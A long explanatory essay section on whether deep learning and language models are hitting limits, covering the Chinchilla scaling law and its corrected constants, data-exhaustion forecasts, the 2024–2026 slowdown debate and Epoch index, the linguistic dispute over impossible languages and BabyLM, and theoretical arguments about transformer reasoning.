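Marcus suggested in 2022 that larger models might already be bringing diminishing returns. In one sense developers took this for granted, because diminishing returns are part of the formula they use to plan training runs. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential version of the formula in 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and published the version that most later work starts from.

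### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data. Hoffmann's team used

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The error on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term, E, is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. It isn't zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the extra error from having only N weights, and the third is the extra error from training on only D tokens.

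The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Lacking the original data, they recovered about 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and computing budget from the position of a dot and its error from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best constants, as a lead author later confirmed. The published margins of error were a sign of the problem, because margins that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

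| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The constants matter because they determine how to spend a budget. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing can afford a larger network or more text, but not both. The best choice is the point where 1% more weights would lower the error as much as 1% more text, which is where

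αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Hoffmann's team tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. With the corrected constants, the two sides of the equation are 0.028 and 0.027, so Chinchilla was nearly balanced. The original constants give 0.029 and 0.041, and imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight. The team had arrived at 20 by two other methods, so the mistake did little practical harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why one ratio can work for budgets of any size. The best ratio is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the computing budget, so it hardly changes as the budget grows if α and β are almost equal.

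Earlier developers had put far too much of their budgets into model size. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per weight, because developers followed a 2020 formula that relied on the early stages of unfinished training runs. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the weights and about the same computing.

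E also varies with the text used, so it is not a fixed property of language. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text and got α = β = 0.353 and an E of about 1.87.

### What a hundred times the computing buys

With the corrected constants, one can estimate the loss of a model ten times larger than Chinchilla and trained on ten times as much text. Training it would take a hundred times as much computing.

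| Weights | Tokens | Computing | Error L | Part of L above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.848 | 0.030 |

An error of 1.974 is equivalent to choosing among about 7.2 (e^1.974) equally likely tokens. The first enlargement lowers this number to 6.6 and the second to 6.3, while the formula's lower limit is 6.2.

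Optimists cite this curve because it never goes flat and because it let developers forecast a large model's error from small ones, while critics cite it because each halving of the error above E takes about 50 times as much computing. The curve cannot settle their dispute, which is about how much a small reduction in error matters.

A forecast of a model's average error, L, does not establish what the model will be able to do. A lower error can greatly improve performance on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 200, whereas a model with 99% accuracy finishes 60% of them. But a lower average error may also come from better guesses at names, dates and stock phrases, which would not help with such a task. Researchers have also found tasks on which larger models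 do worse, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

### Forecasts that computing power or text would run out

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues predicted that computing would "soon be constraining for a range of applications" and would put important benchmark milestones out of reach "if current trajectories hold". They estimated that cutting the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% with existing methods would cost about $100 billion.

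Nobody spent anything like that on ImageNet, and by 2022 the best published error rate was still about 9%. This only weakly supports the forecast, because researchers had found by then that roughly 6% of the test labels were wrong. In their broader warning, Thompson's team underestimated how much companies would pay. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia, a website that charts data from Epoch AI and others, and hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI infrastructure. Thompson's team were right that progress would continue to depend on more computing. They also expected the cost to push researchers towards more efficient methods, and Chinchilla was an early example.

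The other resource is text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected in the 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?* that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, estimating the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicting that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion weights. Training it would take about 46,000 times as much computing as training Chinchilla did. If computing grows fivefold a year from Chinchilla's release in March 2022, somebody could train that model in late 2028. The date would be earlier if developers used more than 20 tokens per weight, which they often do because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

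The period covered by the revised forecast has only just begun. In 2025 Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the estimated stock, but the leading American developers do not publish such figures. The earlier forecast was probably too pessimistic about the quantity of text, and in any case models kept improving through 2026. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating a text up to four times is nearly as good as having new text, though further repetition soon loses its value. Villalobos and colleagues forecast when human-written text would run out, but did not predict a ceiling on ability. They suggested that text written by models, data from other fields and more efficient learning might keep progress going.

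### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later Bloomberg reported that Google's new model had fallen short of the company's expectations and that Anthropic had had difficulties with its own. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that "there is no wall".

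Ilya Sutskever was harder to dismiss, because he had helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition and, as OpenAI's chief scientist, had been among the strongest believers in larger models. He told Reuters that month that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. He then discussed what might come next, including models that reason and act on their own, and did not predict an end to progress.

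OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. It was better than its predecessors but expensive, and it scored below OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on many math and programming tests.

In March 2025, AAAI, the association that had held the 1984 panel on a possible AI winter, published a report that included a survey of AI researchers. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass human cognition. Teun van der Weij noted that about two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Their opinion concerns a distant goal and has no date attached. A researcher could hold it and still expect every new model to be better than the last, though critics have cited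 the survey as evidence of a capability ceiling.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after two years of anticipation. Many users found it a modest improvement or preferred the personality of the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored for paying customers within days. Marcus and other critics took the disappointment as confirmation that scaling had stalled.

That conclusion has two problems. By outside estimates, GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, so it was not a test of what a larger model could do. It also looked like a small step partly because OpenAI had released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On an index of benchmark scores compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation, GPT-5 is 24 points above the original GPT-4. GPT-4 is 21 points above InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 from January 2022, though the index is imprecise for models that old. The two gains were about the same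 size, but the later one took 29 months, compared with 14 for the earlier one.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

By the time of these reports, developers had already begun to put more of their computing elsewhere. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of what it called reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such a model's chain of thought on problems whose answers a program can check. This training needs no further human text, so it partly avoids the shortage that Sutskever described.

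The trained model also uses more computing each time it answers, because it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Developers can use still more by having it try each problem repeatedly and choosing the most common answer. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, then in 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 26 times and any wrong one at most about six times, so the most common answer is nearly always right. Repeated attempts make the result worse if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

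OpenAI tested o1 on a qualifying examination for the US Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o averaged 12%, while o1 scored 74% with one attempt at each problem and 83% when it gave its most common answer from 64 attempts. OpenAI's charts also showed the score rising by roughly equal amounts each time OpenAI multiplied the computing used for reinforcement learning, or for answering, by a constant factor. The new method therefore also has diminishing returns, but in 2024 developers were still at a stage where each gain took relatively little extra computing.

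Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, V3 and the reasoning model R1, allow a fairly clean comparison, because DeepSeek built R1 mainly by applying reinforcement learning to the same pre-trained network as V3. On a later edition of Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month after it, scores 139.7. The difference must have come from what DeepSeek did after pre-training.

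### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index was designed to compare models over periods in which individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI fits all the results together, on the assumption that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − d))),

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand, because the fit infers them from models that have taken several of the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores mean anything. Older scores can shift by a few points when new results come in. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make them look more capable than they are.

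| Model | Released | Index | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Yes |
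| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | Yes |

According to Globaia, the highest score by November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. That score comes from a later edition, in which GPT-4 scores 122, so it is not comparable with scores from the earlier edition. Within the later edition, the best score rose by 52 points in 44 months, or about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI found that the rate of improvement increased by 90% in April 2024, from 8.1 points a year to 15.3, according to AIgazine. Epoch AI links the change to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

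These figures support the view that gains from pre-training alone had slowed. The best evidence is GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model but scored five points below o1, released two months earlier. Marcus also had better grounds than his critics acknowledged when he regraded his essay in March 2024, because the best score had risen by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4.

But in the same table, models without reasoning kept improving. They gained 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5, far more than in the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the acceleration began about five months before the first reasoning model came out. Unless that estimate is off by several months, reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation. Better training data and better methods after pre-training probably contributed, though the index cannot separate their effects from the effect of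 size.

People who think developers got past the wall by another route can point to the progress since o1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the same kind of network in the same kind of small steps, so its gains count as gains for deep learning, and the prediction that deep learning as a whole had stopped improving was wrong. The narrower prediction, that enlarging models and their training text alone would bring disappointing returns, was more accurate, at least for 2024 and early 2025, but it may not describe later models. The Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI credited advances in both pre-training and reinforcement learning when it launched the model in September 2026. This is the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't specify how much each contributed.

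### Costs and current forecasts

Both sides could find examples in 2026 prices. In June The Decoder calculated in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* that the new model scored 5.7% higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on another index, while the cost of a full run of the tests rose from $4,970 to $9,940. Fable 5 may also have been Anthropic's largest public model up to then. The percentage is hard to interpret because the units of such an index are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's index the gap is 4.8 points, about four months of progress at the usual rate. In November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a score 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A scaling law describes how much models improve with more computing when the method stays the same, and methods had evidently improved in the two months between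 those models.

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He had argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning brought quick gains partly because developers had been using very little of it. Doing ten times as much raises a model's total training cost by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of that cost, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. If he is right, the fast progress since 2024 relied partly on low-cost increases in reinforcement learning that developers cannot repeat.

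Others expect progress to speed up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cites the Epoch index to argue that AI systems will probably improve much faster than people expect. Some evidence for this came in November 2026 from METR, which evaluates AI systems and had spent about three months examining internal data at Anthropic. Globaia reports METR's main results. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI systems helping the researchers. It saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months.

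This judgement is about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from other companies, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Writers at the publication Scheme pointed out that a single jump would fit the data as well as a continuing acceleration. But Ord and METR do disagree about 2027. If the best score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year from 174, it will reach about 188 in November 2027. A much lower score would support Ord's view, unless developers had slowed down on purpose.

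## The dispute over language models in linguistics since 2023

The New York Times published an essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They conceded that language models might help with programming or rhymes but said the models had "ineradicable defects". Ordinary tests can settle their claims about what the models can do, but a model could pass every test without refuting their claims about what the models can teach anyone about human language.

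### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

Chomsky and his co-authors thought a language model "may well" misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that there is no point in other people talking to John. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one talking. "John ate" means that John ate something or other, so by analogy a model would interpret the sentence without "Bill" to mean that John won't talk to somebody or other.

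A commenter in a MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), gave ChatGPT the sentence. Its output correctly described John as unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. One informal test is weak evidence, and later models could have learned the answer from the essay. But current LLMs also interpret new sentences of this form correctly, so the example does not show a lasting limit.

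The essay also reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT declined to say whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. Chomsky and his co-authors blamed a lack of intelligence, but they also wrote that programmers restricted what ChatGPT could say about controversial subjects. The refusal may reflect the developers' choices rather than what the network could have produced. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was surprised that many experts critical of LLMs refused to defend the essay.

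The claim about explanation continues Chomsky's argument with Norvig. In the essay's example, "the apple will fall" is a prediction, while "the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity" is an explanation. Chomsky and his co-authors called prediction without explanation pseudoscience "even when successful". A language model can produce either sentence, so its output cannot show whether it explains anything in their sense.

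### Piantadosi and his critics

Also in March 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi circulated a preprint taking the opposite view. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) argues that language models are genuine theories of language. The models learn grammar from text without having one built in, and he took this as evidence against innate grammatical knowledge. The preprint's abstract extends this to "virtually every strong claim" for innateness in Chomsky's school, while the published abstract is a little milder. He acknowledged that models then needed huge amounts of text, but he thought methods for training on small amounts would inevitably improve.

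Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that the central question is the amount of text. They estimate that a child hears at most ten million words a year and speaks mostly grammatically at about age three. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much as a three-year-old has heard.

They also said that no learner can succeed on so little data without constraints. Suppose a rule labels each object yes or no, and objects differ only in ten yes-or-no features, which allows 1,024 different objects. After a learner has seen the labels of 1,000 objects, about 17 million (2²⁴) rules still fit. For each unseen object, half of these rules give yes and half give no, so a learner with no preference among rules can only guess.

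Piantadosi had suggested building helpful biases into the models. Kodner and colleagues asked what such biases would be if not a form of universal grammar, the innate knowledge that Chomsky attributes to children. That use of the term is too broad because, as Pereira had argued in 2000, a restriction on learning need not be specific to language. A preference for links between nearby words, for example, could serve many other purposes.

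### Altering English

The essay's most testable claim is that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language is one that children supposedly could not learn, for example because its grammar depends on counting words instead of grouping them into phrases. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission* by altering English in various ways and training a separate network on each version.

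The table applies their main alterations to the sentence "She feeds the old grey cat fish every morning", treating each word as one token.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | grey every She morning the cat feeds fish old |
| One fixed scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | fish She cat the morning old feeds every grey |
| Fixed reordering within each group of three | the She feeds cat old grey morning fish every |
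| Every second token first, then the rest | She the grey fish morning feeds old cat every |
| Reversal after a marker, R, in a random place | She feeds the R morning every fish cat grey old |
| Verb ending replaced by a marker, S, four words later | She feed the old grey cat S fish every morning |

The ordinary English versions contained the same markers where needed for a fair comparison. The reversal marker was in the same place but the words kept their order, and the verb marker came immediately after the verb.

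Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with a little over 100 million weights, from scratch on each version. They repeated the training from five random starting points. During training, they tested each network on 10,000 new sentences in its own language. They measured perplexity, e^L, which expresses the scaling-law error L as a number of equally likely tokens.

Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity in each comparison. Random order was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed scrambled orders. Reordering within small groups raised perplexity less, reversal raised it less still, and moving the verb marker barely changed it. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the networks' error on the marker alone. That error was lowest when the marker immediately followed the verb. The networks also learned to count four words or tokens to locate the marker, but less well.

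"Mission: Impossible Language Models" (2024) concluded that GPT-2 learns impossible languages less easily than English. The paper's explanation was that a network trained to predict the next token benefits when related words are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

### What the measure can show

The result for random order is poor evidence against Chomsky. Four different words can appear in 24 orders, so if the order is random, even a perfect learner that knows which four words are coming has only a one-in-24 chance of guessing their order. The perplexity is higher because the text is less predictable, whatever the learner's biases. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a related objection, that shuffling every sentence differently amounts to making the network learn many languages at once.

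The other alterations in the table avoid this problem because they can be undone. Each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence of the same length and probability, so a learner that had mastered both languages would have the same perplexity on both. A difference in perplexity therefore shows that one language is harder for the network. But the fixed scrambled orders depend on the length of the sentence, which is not available in advance to a network reading from left to right. That would probably make them hard for any learner. Reversal and counting are better tests of a human-like preference, and they produced small differences.

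Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study had not compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the ordinary English version, the marker comes immediately after the verb, and a rule that counts zero words describes this as well as a rule based on phrases does. The experiment therefore shows that the network learns a short distance more easily than a long one, but not that it learns phrase-based rules more easily than counting rules. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues called the study's ranking of impossible languages arbitrary because it had no measure of how far each one departs from a possible language.

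Evidence about people is also limited. Leivada and colleagues note that activity in the brain's language networks is progressively inhibited when people process impossible structures. That suggests the brain treats such structures differently, but not that a child could never learn them, and nobody has tested that by raising a child on a language such as reversed English.

### Other languages, other results

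*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in 12 languages from four families. The networks were trained on translations of the same sentences, about ten million words in English. In 11 languages, the real language had lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference.

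Pooling the languages made the separation between real and impossible ones less clear. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its tokens reordered in groups of three. A program that classified languages as real or impossible by their perplexities scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

Yang and colleagues also rearranged phrases such as "the three fantastically interesting books" into orders like "books three the fantastically interesting", which no known language uses as its standard order. Surprisingly, all the rearranged versions had lower perplexity than natural text, though the difference was not always significant. They suspected that rearranging the text had made it more regular. English usually puts a number before an adjective but allows "a beautiful five days", and a single fixed order removes such exceptions.

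A second test avoided part of this problem by checking whether each network preferred sentences in the word order it was trained on to the same sentences in another order. Networks trained on real languages showed this preference more consistently than networks trained on the two orders that no language uses, so the answer depended on the choice of measure.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 did not generally learn real languages more easily than altered ones. They trained it on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about as many as expected by chance. In most cases the two learning curves nearly coincided, and reversed English and Italian were slightly easier to learn than the originals.

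This supports Chomsky's claim, but not conclusively. One alteration only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence, so a large difference was unlikely, and counting wins gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and changed some training settings, and they concede that these choices could have affected the result. They reply that a sound measure of human-like learning should not be so sensitive to such choices, which is a good objection to their own use of perplexity as well as the other side's.

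### Larger models

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports that models learned impossible languages less well than natural ones. It measures prediction error as well as perplexity, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since perplexity is calculated from that error.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, with up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered English than on the matching ordinary version.

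| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Fixed order for each length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Every second token first | 30% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Reversal after a marker | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words later | 33% | 13% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

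Jia and colleagues conclude that large models learn impossible languages nearly as well as natural ones, as long as the change that produced them can be reversed. Languages with a random order remain hard to learn, which is expected if no learner can predict that order.

But these figures do not measure how models learn a first language, because Meta and Alibaba had already trained Llama and Qwen on trillions of tokens before Jia and colleagues trained them further on altered English. That earlier training also makes it hard to attribute the difference between GPT-2 and the others to size. The Qwen models allow a better comparison because they started with the same amount of training text. Their gaps changed little between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and most of the narrowing appears only in the largest model.

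Even if Chomsky is right about impossible languages, that would not limit what language models can do. A network that learns English and reversed English equally well has an ability that people may lack. Like Pinker and Prince's objection about reversed words, his claim concerns why human languages resemble each other. It may also matter for how efficiently a model learns, since a learner that considers fewer possible languages can need less evidence to choose among them.

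### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from limited evidence. Entrants may use up to 100 million words of training text, or ten million in a harder category. The standard collection includes speech to children, telephone conversations, film subtitles, books and simplified encyclopedia articles.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT from the University of Oslo, scored about 86% after training on 100 million words and about 81% after training on 10 million. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers about 89% of the time. The same model scored under 60% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing scores 50%.

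The small gap on grammar is less impressive than it looks. Before the first competition, Kodner and colleagues had examined BLiMP's questions on subject-verb agreement and found that the subject is right next to the verb in two thirds of them. The rest include sentences like "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", where a model should ignore "senators". But in every question the subject is the first noun, so a program that always matched the verb to the first noun would get them all right without any grasp of phrases. Because of these flaws, a high score cannot rule out that a model uses shortcuts, though the flaws do not prove that it does.

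The word limit is also generous. Kodner and colleagues equate 100 million words with what a child hears by about age ten, but English-speaking children use most major constructions by three or four, after hearing at most a third as many words. The ten-million-word category is closer to what those children have heard. It is at least a year's worth of speech by Kodner and colleagues' figure, while Yang and colleagues describe it as the first two to five years' worth.

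Early winners also had an advantage over children, because they went through their text many more times than a child hears a conversation. The organisers restricted the number of passes in 2025. Children have different advantages, because they see what people are talking about and get answers, while most entrants' models receive only text.

### What a success would prove

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate knowledge of language. If a network with no built-in grammar trained on what a three-year-old has heard and then passed well-designed tests, it would refute the claim that no learner could learn grammar without such knowledge. But it would not show that children lack that knowledge, because two systems can reach the same result by different means. Kodner and colleagues compare drawing that conclusion about children to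 inferring from a jet aircraft that birds burn fuel.

One network's failure would give Chomsky's supporters only limited evidence, since a better network could still succeed. Kodner and colleagues accept this, but they think failures are more informative than successes because a failure at least rules out that network as a model of how a child learns language.

A more revealing test gives a network examples that fit two rules and checks which one it learns, as in Chomsky's example of the child learning to form questions. Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni ran such a test in 2020 on a small artificial data set. Transformers and recurrent networks with attention apparently learned a rule based on nested structure, while convolutional networks and recurrent networks without attention learned one based on the order of the items. Kodner and colleagues rightly cite this as proof that networks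 have biases. But attention also works well on images, so a bias that favours nested structure need not be specific to language.

Millière thinks experiments that control a network's training text could help test theories of how children learn, but he calls the evidence so far tentative. No BabyLM result has yet shown that a network can learn a child's grammar from a child's experience, but the results weaken the claim that statistical learning needs billions of words to make any progress in learning grammar.

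### Prediction and explanation

Piantadosi compares language models to a network that helps a physicist decide whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared. Kodner and colleagues reply that the physicist already has both hypotheses, and the network only helps choose between them. They prefer the example of Ptolemy, whose astronomy put the Earth at the centre and at first predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's did. They also point out that tests like BLiMP exist because linguists worked out which distinctions to look for.

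This is a strong argument against treating a trained network as a finished theory. It is a weaker argument against using one as evidence, because researchers can remove sentences from a network's training text or change its internal activity, which they cannot do with a child. Kallini and colleagues explained a small part of how a language model works by exchanging activity between two runs of the same network. They traced how information about a singular or plural subject reached the marker, and found that the network handled the counting rule in much the same way as the ordinary one, though it learned to do so later.

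Some generative linguists, as members of Chomsky's school call themselves, have accepted part of the criticism. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, writes that the field deserves Piantadosi's ruthless criticism. He finds that the evidence on the poverty of the stimulus partly supports this criticism, and he wants the field to become more rigorous. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, answers that rigour has little to do with the crisis, which she attributes to the field's limited social ambitions.

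Neither side now has much reason to dispute that LLMs can write fluent, grammatical English. Kodner and colleagues called GPT-4's performance remarkable, though they rejected nearly everything Piantadosi inferred from such models. The two sides still disagree about how little data a network could learn a language from, and about whether a network that learned from so little would explain how children learn language.

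## Reasoning and discovery as the proposed limit, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 few people doubted that language models could write fluent text, and many critics now proposed reasoning as the limit. They argued that a model that produces one token at a time cannot keep a long argument on track, or that it can only recombine what people have already written. Some offered proofs and others ran experiments. Since May 2026, language models have been solving open problems in mathematics.

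### Compounding errors

In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a short calculation against LLMs. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

(1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.01, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

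The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk, which is doubtful, since most tokens in a calculation are nearly forced and a few are hard. It also assumes that an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong. Suppose instead that a model with an uncorrected error has a probability c of putting it right at each further token. The probability p of being on track then changes from one token to the next by the rule

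p′ = (1 − e)p + c(1 − p),

and settles at c/(c + e). With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, that is 91%, for 100 tokens and for 1,000. Length no longer matters, and accuracy depends on how quickly the model notices its mistakes. If it never notices them, c is zero and LeCun's formula returns.

Reasoning models can detect some of their mistakes. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that one of its models began rechecking its earlier steps during reinforcement learning, without having been shown examples of this. But a model can only do this if it has room to write text it will later discard. LeCun's formula is still a good reason for caution about long answers that have to be right the first time.

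LeCun has not changed his mind about LLMs. He left Meta after announcing in November 2025 that he would start a company to build "world models". Such a system would predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable details. It would plan by searching for actions whose predicted outcome meets a goal. He still thinks a model cannot learn to do this from text alone. His world models would also be deep networks, so he is predicting a ceiling for LLMs and not for deep learning.

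### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. A person finds the ball by following it through the swaps in order. A transformer that answers immediately uses a fixed number of layers, regardless of the number of swaps.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that such a transformer, if it stores numbers with limited precision, can compute only what networks of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can compute. Longer inputs allow more units per layer but no more layers. Most complexity theorists believe that no such network can solve the cup problem for every n without becoming impractically large, but this was unproven when Merrill and Sabharwal published. Their proof therefore did not establish that one-pass transformers fail at the cup problem.

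Chain of thought removes this limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, the next step requires only that position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers can solve every problem that a finite-state machine can, including this one, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. The theorems don't establish whether transformers learn to solve these problems in training.

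### Two proofs about learning

*Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) claimed to prove that an LLM cannot learn the meaning of "every". The model reads a string such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue" and has to judge whether it fits the sentence "every object is blue". The paper counts the word as learned only if the probability the model assigns to every fitting string stays above a fixed threshold, however long the string is.

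A language model cannot meet that condition, because it multiplies probabilities as a string gets longer. If each object is equally likely to be blue or not, a string about ten objects has a probability of 1/1,024. But the model can still answer "yes" with 99% confidence when asked whether every object in the string is blue. One recurrent unit that switches off permanently at the first object that isn't blue gives the right answer at any length. A second version of the proof assumes a learner that starts with no preference among hypotheses. Such a learner can only guess, as in Kodner and colleagues' example. Asher and colleagues' claim that LLMs come with no guarantee of using "every" correctly is better supported.

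In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a broader claim, that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. They imagined an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method. She has to find a program of limited size that, in a randomly chosen situation, behaves as a human might noticeably more often than chance. They proved that if some method could always do this in a practical amount of time, then randomised programs could quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all computer scientists think that is impossible. The team also concluded that present systems are at best decoys.

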